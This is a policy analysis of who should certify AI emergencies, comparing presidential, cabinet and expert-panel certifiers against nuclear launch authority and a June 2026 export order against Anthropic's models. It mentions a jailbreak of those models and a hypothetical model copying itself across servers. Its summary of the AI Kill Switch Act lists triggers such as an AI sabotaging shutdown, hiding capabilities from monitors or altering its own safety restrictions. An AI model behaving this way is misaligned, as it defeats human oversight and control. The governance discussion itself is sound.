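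However, the president's command of the agencies is mainly a reason to let the president *use* emergency powers. Another body could certify the emergency and leave the response to the president, as Rossiter recommended. The president's access to secrets is a somewhat better argument for presidential certification, but intelligence agencies could brief another certifier if the law required it. Speed is a reason to prefer the president only over certifiers who need more time than the danger allows.

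### The case against

Presidents rarely have the technical knowledge to judge whether a model can be contained. The NEA does not require them to consult their advisers, examine evidence or write down their reasons. If experts disagreed about the odds of containment, the president would have to choose which group to trust, and the public might never learn which. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to consult others and give written reasons.

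The more familiar objection is that the president would gain power by certifying an emergency. In 1952, when the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson suspected that the Constitution's framers had foreseen that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies." He thought such powers were compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controlled them.

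Congress once separated the power to certify an emergency from the power to respond to it. Under a 1792 act, the president could not call out state militias against an insurrection until a Supreme Court justice or district judge had certified that local law enforcement could not handle it. President Washington obtained this certification before sending militia against the Whiskey Rebellion, a violent tax revolt, in 1794. The act expired after two years. Separate certification can therefore work in a real crisis, though an insurrection in 1794 developed far more slowly than a software incident would.

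For decades presidents used the NEA more sparingly than its wording required. Outside IEEPA, they declared only five emergencies before 2019, and Goitein judges that all five responded to sudden events, such as Hurricane Katrina. Then Trump used a declaration to pay for a border wall that Congress had declined to fund in full, and Biden later relied on the pandemic emergency to try to cancel student debt. Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with Biden's eleven in four years. The earlier restraint came from custom, like the early limits on Roman dictators, and it broke down without any change in the law.

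Goitein campaigns for limits on these powers, so her judgments about which emergencies were real deserve some caution. But Canaparo and Larkin, writing for an institution with very different politics, also conclude that presidents of both parties have abused emergency powers. The record is good evidence that presidents are tempted to misuse these powers. It is much weaker evidence of how well a president would judge a real technical danger, because most of the disputed emergencies concerned familiar policy problems whose facts were not especially hard to understand.

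The president could also fail to declare a real emergency. A government that has staked its economic policy on AI may not want to announce that a leading lab has lost control of a model, and the White House lists leading the world in AI among its priorities. The NEA gives other officials no way to petition for a declaration and sets no deadline for deciding.

### The invented case under existing law

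In the hypothetical case of the escaped model, the president could sign a declaration within minutes of hearing the news on Friday evening, based only on the lab's phone call. Congress would be notified and the declaration published afterward.

The White House lawyers would then have to name a statute. If some copies had reached foreign servers, IEEPA might let the president bar US companies from dealing with the firms hosting them and freeze those firms' US assets. It would give no clear authority over copies on US servers. Section 706 would offer little without a proclaimed threat of war, and using it could disconnect the hospitals and banks the government was trying to protect. The president could also call reservists to active duty, as George W. Bush did in September 2001, but that would not create authority to shut down a private company's computers.

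If the lab cooperated, it could shut down its own systems, and the president might need few of these powers. If it refused, the Commerce Department could send an export letter without any declaration. The letter might restrict foreign access to the lab's model, but it would do little about copies that had already left.

The declaration would remain in force through the election and for up to a year, even if engineers deleted the last copy on Saturday. During that time, the president could invoke further statutes by executive order, including some of the nearly 100 powers that require only a declaration. These powers matter so close to a vote. After Trump lost the 2020 election, one of his attorneys urged him to seize voting machines under IEEPA. Goitein argues that IEEPA would not have permitted this and other laws forbade it. A court might well agree, but it might not rule before polling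 day.

If the president declined to sign, no other official could issue the declaration under the NEA that the experts who feared the model would spread wanted. They could ask Congress to act or try to persuade the Commerce Department to use its export powers, but the president could veto a bill and overrule the department.

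## Nuclear launch authority as a model for one-person decisions

US policy already lets the president alone order the use of nuclear weapons. This resembles certifying an emergency because one person judges whether a danger justifies an extreme response, although a launch order requires no signed finding and unlocks no standby powers. If there is a good reason for this arrangement, it might also support letting one person certify an AI emergency that moved as fast as a nuclear attack.

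### From warning to launch

If a country fired ballistic missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost instantly. According to *All the King's Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists study (Knight-Boyle, 2025), military teams would then assess how confident they were that the attack was real and alert increasingly senior people, though in a massive surprise attack they would probably call the president at once. Ground radars, which work on a different physical principle from the satellites, could detect the missiles about ten minutes after launch.

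The president would join an emergency conference, where the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would explain the strike options. Planners draw up these options in advance, lawyers review them, and a military aide keeps them near the president at all times in a briefcase called the "football". *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) reports that the briefing may last as little as 30 seconds and that key advisers have often failed to join such conferences in time.

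The president would then state a choice and give a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves that the order comes from the president but doesn't test whether the decision is sound. The Pentagon would send the launch crews a coded message of about 150 characters. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the crews received the message, and nobody could recall them.

The U.S. president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, and the defense secretary's only role is to advise. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Crews in underground bunkers would not know why the president had given the order, so they could hardly judge whether it was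 legal.

Short missile flight times are the usual justification for letting the president alone order a nuclear launch. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about half that. Some analysts estimate that detection and transmission would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. Waiting longer could mean losing the land-based missiles and the command network. But submarines would probably survive, and Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War* that the president may choose to "ride out" an attack and respond later. The deadline therefore results partly from keeping vulnerable missiles ready to fire.

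### Keeping the decision from the military

The president's authority over nuclear weapons began as a way to keep the military from using them without his approval. The Secretary of War approved the order to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and President Truman had little part in it. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, an online history from The President and the Bomb, dates the shift to presidential control to 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing. The general in charge of the bomb project reported that another bomb could be dropped in about a week. The Army's chief of staff replied that no one was to release it without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

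Truman suspected that the armed forces would treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. A 1946 law put atomic weapons in the custody of a civilian commission, so the military could not use one until the president handed it over. Truman never handed over more than nine complete weapons. In 1948 the Secretary of the Army asked who could authorize the use of atomic weapons, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff might do so on their own. He wanted a clear answer so that the response to a sudden attack would not be delayed. That September a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, gave the decision to the president.

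Truman's officials established the president's launch authority by directive, without a statute on who could order a launch. The Congressional Research Service describes the authority as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief, but *The President and the Bomb* finds that people made that argument only later. President Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision and that he had the power because of history.

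Presidential launch authority was originally meant to take the decision away from people who held the weapons and might be too ready to use them. That is a reason to give the decision to a civilian, but not a reason to give it to only one. Under a 1943 agreement, the United States needed Britain's consent to use the bomb against another country.

The need for speed later weakened presidential control as well. Blair reports that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders extensive advance authority to release nuclear weapons, an arrangement the government rolled back at the end of the Cold War. A system that relies on one decision-maker needs deputies because an attack could kill that person or cut off communications, but deputies bring back some of the risk that Truman wanted to remove.

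### Proposals for a second consent

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president because an attack seems to be under way from cases in which the president wakes up the military to order a strike. Most proposals to share launch authority concern the second kind of case.

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, would require two certifications before a first strike. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy, and neither requirement would apply under enemy attack. Betts and Waxman wanted to prevent rash orders, but also to keep officers from disobeying a justified order because they doubted it. Their plan would give officers firm legal grounds to refuse an uncertified order and make it harder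 for a hacker to insert a false one.

Senator Edward Markey's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* and its House counterpart would require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. Earlier versions required a declaration of war that specifically authorized nuclear use. Representative Scott Peters's 2025 bill would instead have the defense secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. Dumbacher thought the bills unlikely to advance, although 61 percent of Americans in one poll were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. The war in Iran revived the debate in May 2026, when Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president's psychological traits increased the risk of an unwise launch.

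In *Unchecked and Unbalanced*, Singh (2018) describes launch authority as highly centralized in the United States, Britain, France and North Korea, and more collective in China, India, Israel and Pakistan. A country can therefore share launch authority and still have a nuclear deterrent, though outsiders know little about how these systems would work in a crisis.

### Deterrence and delay

The main reply to the reformers is that a threat deters only if the enemy believes the president can carry it out. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argues that extra approvals would add delay and lead enemies to doubt that US weapons would work when needed. Allies under US protection might doubt it too, and build their own nuclear weapons. Whitlark proposes that officials consult Congress in peacetime about when the country might use force, and train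 leaders for the decision.

Betts and Waxman's exemption for enemy attack answers much of the objection about delay, because a president considering a first strike may have hours or days. It answers less of the objection about deterrence, since the United States also threatens first use to protect its allies. Singh gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might respond to chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones. Under the 2017 version of Markey's bill, the president could not have made that threat credibly without prior approval from Congress. The example also shows how much deterrence depends on appearance, because the administration had already privately ruled out using nuclear weapons.

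Singh considers Congress too slow and divided to share the decision, since the House might authorize a strike that the Senate refused. He prefers agreement within the executive branch, similar to Betts and Waxman's plan. Blair also considers that plan one of the strongest, but warns that the attorney general's certificate could become a rubber stamp unless lawyers set firm guidelines beforehand.

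Knight-Boyle is more skeptical. Officials might disagree about whether an attack was under way, and so about whether the exemption applied. A defense secretary whom the president appointed would be a weak check. If the law required a second signature for every launch, an attack that killed the second official could leave the country unable to respond. She concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control weapons she would rather see eliminated. Her conclusion depends on the special features of nuclear weapons, so it supports letting one person certify an AI emergency only to the extent that such an emergency shares those features.

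### Testing the analogy

A president cannot recall a missile after launch, but a company can usually switch a model back on. The Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models within the month. A mistaken shutdown could still do permanent harm, for instance to a patient whose hospital lost a service, but far less than a mistaken launch. One person can therefore justify acting quickly on weaker evidence. But reversibility also makes it easier to involve others, because a second body can review a shutdown while it is in force, whereas a review after a launch would come too late.

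In an AI emergency, the harm from delay may be irreversible, because no order can reliably remove copies of a model that have already spread. A few responses would also be as irreversible as a nuclear launch, such as destroying the only copy of a model or bombing a foreign data center. The reformers' argument for requiring a second person's consent applies almost as strongly to those responses.

Warning of a missile attack comes from equipment that the government built. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that the nuclear command and warning network contains about 250 ground, space and airborne systems. Much of the early evidence of an AI emergency would instead be in the developer's own logs, so a president might learn of it no sooner than any other certifier.

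Purpose-built warning systems have also produced false alarms. In 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii pushed the wrong button and told residents that a missile was coming, and the agency took 38 minutes to text a correction. Even accurate sensors cannot detect whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Similarly, a log might prove that a model had copied itself without showing what the copies could do. The military's practice of comparing two independent sources would work well for AI, since officials could check a lab's logs against records from the companies whose servers held the copies.

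Physics determines a missile's flight time, but AI emergencies have no similar fixed timescale. Software can spread in minutes, yet people may take days to notice. A lab that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may have weeks to respond if it can keep the model secure.

The nuclear system is also fast because people have prepared it for decades. A president who signed an AI order within a minute would gain little if engineers then needed a day to work out which servers to disconnect. If the engineers had prepared the options, tested the communications and kept someone on duty, an official other than the president could sign just as quickly. Authentication would be useful whoever signed the order, because a forged shutdown order could cut off hospitals and banks.

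Deterrence, the strongest argument against sharing launch authority, mostly does not apply to AI emergencies. An enemy government may hold back because it fears retaliation, but a president's power to close a lab afterward cannot deter an accident. The argument still has some force when a foreign state uses AI to attack, though the president would already command the military response.

No president since Truman has used a nuclear weapon. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of how each president dealt with launch authority, found that presidents were mostly horrified by the plans for nuclear war and sought to avoid nuclear use. This is encouraging evidence about one-person decisions, but the horror of the weapon may explain presidents' restraint better than the launch procedure does. Presidents have declared national emergencies far more freely, and shutting down a model would inspire little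 of the same dread.

### Which AI events resemble a launch decision

The nuclear model fits some AI events much better than others. Nobody has measured how much time officials would have in each case, so the times below are rough judgments.

| AI event | Time to decide | Does the case for one person carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A model is copying itself across the internet or attacking hospital networks | Perhaps minutes or hours | Yes, for a first order that others can reverse |
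| A foreign state is using AI in an attack | Perhaps minutes | Yes, though the president's military powers may already be enough |
| A lab finds a dangerous ability in a model that it still controls | Days or weeks | Mostly no, because others have time to examine the evidence |
| Someone has published a dangerous model's weights | Perhaps hours before copies spread widely | Briefly, for orders to take the copies down |
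| AI is gradually eliminating jobs | Months or years | No |

Feaver's distinction also helps separate cases that look alike. In the invented case, the lab calls the government on Friday evening, much as the military would wake the president. If the copies are still spreading, there is a fair argument for letting one person order the lab to cut its connections that night. If instead no lab had reported anything and the president ordered a company to shut down three weeks before the election, the order would look more like a first strike, and the reformers' demand for a second consent would be much harder to reject.

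A law that treated the two situations differently would face Knight-Boyle's problem of deciding which one applied. The problem would be worse for AI, because officials could stretch "imminent" to cover almost any worrying test result, and there would be no satellite or radar data to check their claim against.

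## A department head as certifier

Both House bills of July 2026 would make a cabinet secretary the certifier. A secretary could sign an order as quickly as a president, without waiting for the members of a panel to receive the evidence, meet and agree. A secretary also has more direct access to the evidence than a president. The Commerce Department, for example, contains both the bureau that runs export controls and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, so the commerce secretary can question the people who did the testing. A president would more often hear a summary of their work.

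A secretary is also easier to hold to account than a president. The Senate confirms cabinet secretaries, committees question them in public, and the president can dismiss one who makes a bad finding. A secretary also gains less by certifying, because signing under a single statute gives only the powers in that statute, while a president's declaration opens many powers unrelated to the danger.

A secretary who fears dismissal may simply carry out the president's decision. Departments also have their own missions. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, and the Department of Homeland Security takes the blame for attacks and disasters, so given the same evidence, their heads might weigh the harm of a false alarm differently. Congress's choice of department would therefore partly determine how strong the evidence must be to certify an emergency.

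### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used this kind of authority against an AI model for the first time. He acted under export law, not an emergency statute, but the order worked much like a certification because one official found a danger and the finding took legal effect at once.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers worked with the company before the release and together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

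The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers that described a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a private letter that immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Within hours the company had withdrawn both models from everyone.

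The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on the case. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specifics about the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked for the legal basis, the technical evaluations behind the finding, the criteria for lifting the controls and the name of whoever would decide to lift them. They also asked whether other models still on sale had the same abilities.

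The department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick explained that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with U.S. interests (Bove, 2026).

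At a House budget hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the export bureau, confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that CAISI handles such assessments (S&P Global (2026)).

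The episode supports the claim that a secretary can act fast. Lutnick signed three days after the models went on sale, late on a Friday, when a panel might not have met. Ending the controls took 18 days, during which Anthropic and its customers had no published criteria to work toward. Congress got answers from the department, including the admission about interagency review, but the hearing came after the controls had ended, and the official who testified had not signed the letter.

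### The legal basis

The letter cited two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of serving military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had often used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

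Lawyers' main doubt was whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export bureau had concluded that remote use of cloud software, with no transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, which implies that many members thought the department lacked this power. Mayer Brown also finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to restrict every foreign person. The four House members also asked whether the department had skipped the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets for identifying an emerging technology.

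The department had arguments on its side. A foreign lab can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, so access may transfer some of the technology after all. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also suggested that a model's dangerous answers might themselves be exports, because export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but added that a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

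However the courts rule, the statute led to a poorly targeted order. Export law regulates what crosses a border or reaches a foreigner, so a secretary worried about a flaw in a model's safeguards could restrict the model only by its users' nationality. A power written for AI could have let Lutnick order Anthropic to disable the model's cybersecurity features and leave the rest running.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

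David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein presents alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable operate as a cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly used export controls as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, not on a phone call.

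Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. It said the technique consisted mainly of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

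Anthropic's tests are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government has published nothing comparable. But the company ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. The tests also covered only the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so they do not show what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI, which Kessler named as the department's assessor, thought highly of safeguards that the department had judged inadequate, although it may have reached that view only after the order.

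If the government's account is right, the company was judging the safety of its own product and had already turned down a voluntary fix, so the certifier needed power to act without its consent. Temporary secrecy would also make sense, since publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Neither point explains why Anthropic received no written evidence, or why the department could not have sent Congress a classified finding.

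If Anthropic is right, a simple comparison with other models could have shown that the order was a false alarm. Both sides agreed that the jailbreak existed but disagreed about how much it added to what attackers could already do with other models, which testers can check in days or less. A statute could let the secretary sign first, then require this comparison within, say, five days and give the company the results. On Anthropic's account, this would have cut the disruption from more than two weeks to less than one.

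The two accounts also conflict on whether Anthropic refused to act before the letter arrived. The House members asked when officials first raised their concerns and whether they had sought a voluntary pause. A dated record of the request and the reply would have settled the disagreement.

Other circumstances raised suspicion that the stated reason was a pretext. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that Lutnick's stated reason was false, because an official hostile to Anthropic can welcome a justified order. But without published reasons, outsiders had little evidence to weigh against the suspicion. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat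 and what Anthropic had to do about it.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

Two of the four House members who wrote to Lutnick, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, put forward their own emergency bills the following month. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would keep the power at Commerce but require written reasons. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would move it to the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. The July text of the House bill requires consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but it sets no deadline and gives neither official a veto, so a short phone call might be enough.

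The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- An AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator had not intended, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
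- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

The first, third and fourth triggers require no actual harm, so an AI agent that hid a shortcut from its monitor while writing code would seem to qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, so a trivial incident should not lead to a shutdown. But if many companies have such incidents every month, the Secretary could choose whom to pursue, and a hostile Secretary would nearly always have a legal ground for acting against a disfavored lab.

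The bill's triggers would probably not have covered the June case. The government feared people would misuse Fable, while the bill's incidents mostly concern a model that acts against its developer's wishes. No deaths or large losses had occurred either, and a demonstration by researchers looks like structured testing. The bill would have left a dangerous product on sale if Sacks's account is right, or prevented a false alarm if Anthropic's is.

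After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress on the incident and the determination behind the order. The bill sets no deadline for that report and no standard of proof for the determination. It would also exempt nonpublic information submitted by companies from freedom-of-information laws. This would protect trade secrets but make the determination harder for outsiders to check.

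If the company asked the Secretary to reconsider, the order would stay in force while it waited for an answer. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and no answer within that time would count as a refusal. Orders have no end date, so a company that also lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., would depend on the Secretary to withdraw the order. The bill lists no conditions for withdrawal.

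After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, a company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The act would cover only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. At the maximum fine, 25 days of defiance would cost a company at that minimum a year's revenue, while a lab earning $20 billion a year could in theory pay for 1,000 days. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court. The minimum would also exclude a start-up that had built a powerful model but hardly sold it, unless the department changed the definition by rule.

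The bill's main advantage over the June order is the range of responses it offers. The department's rules could require companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one capability or suspend a single user, a set of options Lutnick did not have.

### A state power and a new department

California may create its own certifier. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom announced recommendations that would require companies to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the recommendations, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Four outside experts advised on the report, and the agency that wrote it consulted the state's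 Office of Emergency Services. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The governor's summary gives the shutdown authority to "the state" without naming an official. The legislature would have to decide whether the governor, an agency head or someone else signs the order. That person could act when a federal secretary refused to, which would lower the risk of a missed emergency. It would also raise the risk of a false alarm, because either government could stop a model. Several leading labs have their headquarters in California, and a shutdown there could cut off users across the country who have no vote in the state. When Newsom announced the recommendations, he accused President Trump of "allowing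 the fox to guard the henhouse", and the administration's supporters would probably see a state shutdown order as partisan.

Senator Sanders's bill would create a federal department for AI. Its secretary could have more technical staff than the head of a general department and no duty to promote trade. But a department that oversees one industry hears mostly from that industry, and its budget and standing might grow with each emergency its secretary certified. A secretary of homeland security has other disasters to handle and so has less to gain from certifying an AI emergency.

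### Acting without a finding

In the fall of 2026, federal officials restrained AI companies without any formal finding. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer at least three leading labs had been telling the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China might steal it.

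Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's work came to a near standstill in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. These details come from two anonymous sources, and VandeHei thought it unclear whether every lab had complied. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) did not announce a pause. The companies said they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, reported them promptly to the government and restricted access to the findings. They also endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

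The NSA has also drafted rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the request, saying the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking because it has such a strong interest in encryption. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would continue research that Americans could not do. Both may be right, since a short pause could give banks and browser makers time to adopt stronger encryption even if it could not stop rivals for long.

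An informal request has a serious defect as a way of certifying danger. Lutnick's letter was at least signed and cited a law, and a customer could sue over it. Researchers who lose months of work to an unpublished request have no finding to contest and no date when the request expires. The government may also have used informal pressure more widely. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime."

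Companies may cooperate partly because the secretary has the formal power to stop a model with one private letter, and the secretary may therefore seldom need to send one. On the day Lutnick eased the Mythos controls, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

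### The invented case

In the invented case, the Commerce Secretary could repeat the June method on Friday night and name only the escaped, unreleased model. Hospitals and banks would be unaffected, since they don't use it. But the licence requirement would bar the lab's foreign employees from working on the model, and some of them might be the people best able to contain it. Rozenshtein raised this danger in June, and Lutnick took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff. If the Secretary named all the lab's models, the lab might have to shut them down for everyone, as Anthropic did, and the hospitals and banks would lose access.

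Suppose the AI Kill Switch Act were law and the department had decided that it covered unreleased models. The Homeland Security Secretary would call the Commerce Secretary, and could sign the order even if the Commerce Secretary objected that a shutdown would frighten the markets. The order could require the lab to cut its own systems off from the escaped copies and keep hospitals on an earlier version. The lab would have until Sunday evening to ask for reconsideration and might wait until the following Friday for an answer. By then the election would be about two weeks away. If the engineers deleted the last copy in the meantime, no deadline would require the Homeland Security Secretary to lift the order before the vote.

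Officials might prefer to phone the lab and ask it to shut down. A lab that had reported its own accident would probably agree, and the companies whose servers held the copies might help too. This could be the fastest response, but a hospital that lost its service might never learn that the government had asked for the shutdown, and a court would have no order to review.

A president who wanted no bad news before the election could tell the secretary not to sign, and the public might hear nothing. If the secretary insisted, the president would have to overrule or dismiss them, and a dismissal that weekend would alert Congress and the press to the dispute. A president who is the only certifier can refuse without any such public sign. This safeguard depends on the secretary being willing to lose the job, which no statute can require.

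## An independent expert panel as certifier

A department head who defies a president risks dismissal, and few department heads could judge for themselves whether anyone can contain a runaway AI model. Supporters of an independent expert panel want to solve both problems by having people who understand the evidence, and whose careers do not depend on the president, certify the emergency.

### The case for experts

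Many of the disputed facts in an AI emergency are technical, such as how much the June 2026 jailbreak helped attackers. A panel of experienced testers could have examined that question without judging its own product or its own order. A panel can also investigate a disagreement, while a president who hears two summaries can do little more than choose between them. In the invented case, a panel could ask both groups of experts what they assume, such as whether the copies can pay for new servers. It might find that most of the gap between their estimates of 5 and 40 percent comes from one assumption that engineers could check overnight.

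Panel members don't run for office, so they have less reason than a president to let an upcoming election influence a finding. They have other motives, including reputation and ties to the labs, but these don't depend on when elections are held.

Panels also tend to give written reasons, including those of members who disagree. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, long worked this way. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, federal judge Brian Murphy (2026) cites evidence of how the committee considered extending the human papillomavirus vaccine to adults aged 27 to 45. It worked through a standard list of questions and found that the need was uncertain, the benefits varied between people and the costs were high. It therefore left the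 choice to doctors and patients instead of recommending the vaccine for everyone in that group. A panel on AI could reach a similarly limited conclusion, such as that one capability should be restricted, and outsiders could check each step of its reasoning.

Expertise cannot settle how to weigh one group's losses against another's, so Congress could limit the panel to estimating the odds. For example, Congress might set the threshold by statute at a one-in-ten chance that the model will spread beyond control, and the panel would judge whether the evidence meets it. But a single threshold would fit some cases badly, because shutting down a small lab does far less harm than shutting down a supplier to every hospital.

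### Advice, consent and binding findings

Legislators can give a panel one of three degrees of power. An advisory panel offers an opinion that the official may ignore. A gatekeeping panel must make a finding before the official may act, but the official can still decline to act. A binding panel makes a finding that the official must act on.

These designs guard against different errors. A gatekeeping panel can stop a false alarm, but it cannot make a reluctant official respond to a real emergency. A binding panel can do both, but it would let unelected experts close a company. An advisory panel can prevent neither error, though an official who ignores its published advice will have to explain why if things go wrong.

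US law gives the vaccine committee a mix of these powers. It advises the CDC's director, who may adopt or reject its advice. Private insurers must cover a vaccine free of charge only if the committee has recommended it and the director has adopted the recommendation, so the committee is a gatekeeper there. Under a program for low-income children, the health secretary must buy vaccines according to a list the committee draws up, which is close to a binding finding. Congress can therefore decide separately for each power how much weight an expert finding carries.

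### The WHO's emergency committee

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, the director-general of the World Health Organization decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general first consults an advisory emergency committee, whose members he or she picks from a roster of experts.

In June 2022 the committee considered mpox, a viral disease that was spreading in dozens of countries where it had rarely appeared before, and advised against declaring an emergency. It met again on 21 July, when nine members opposed a declaration and six favored one. Two days later the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway.

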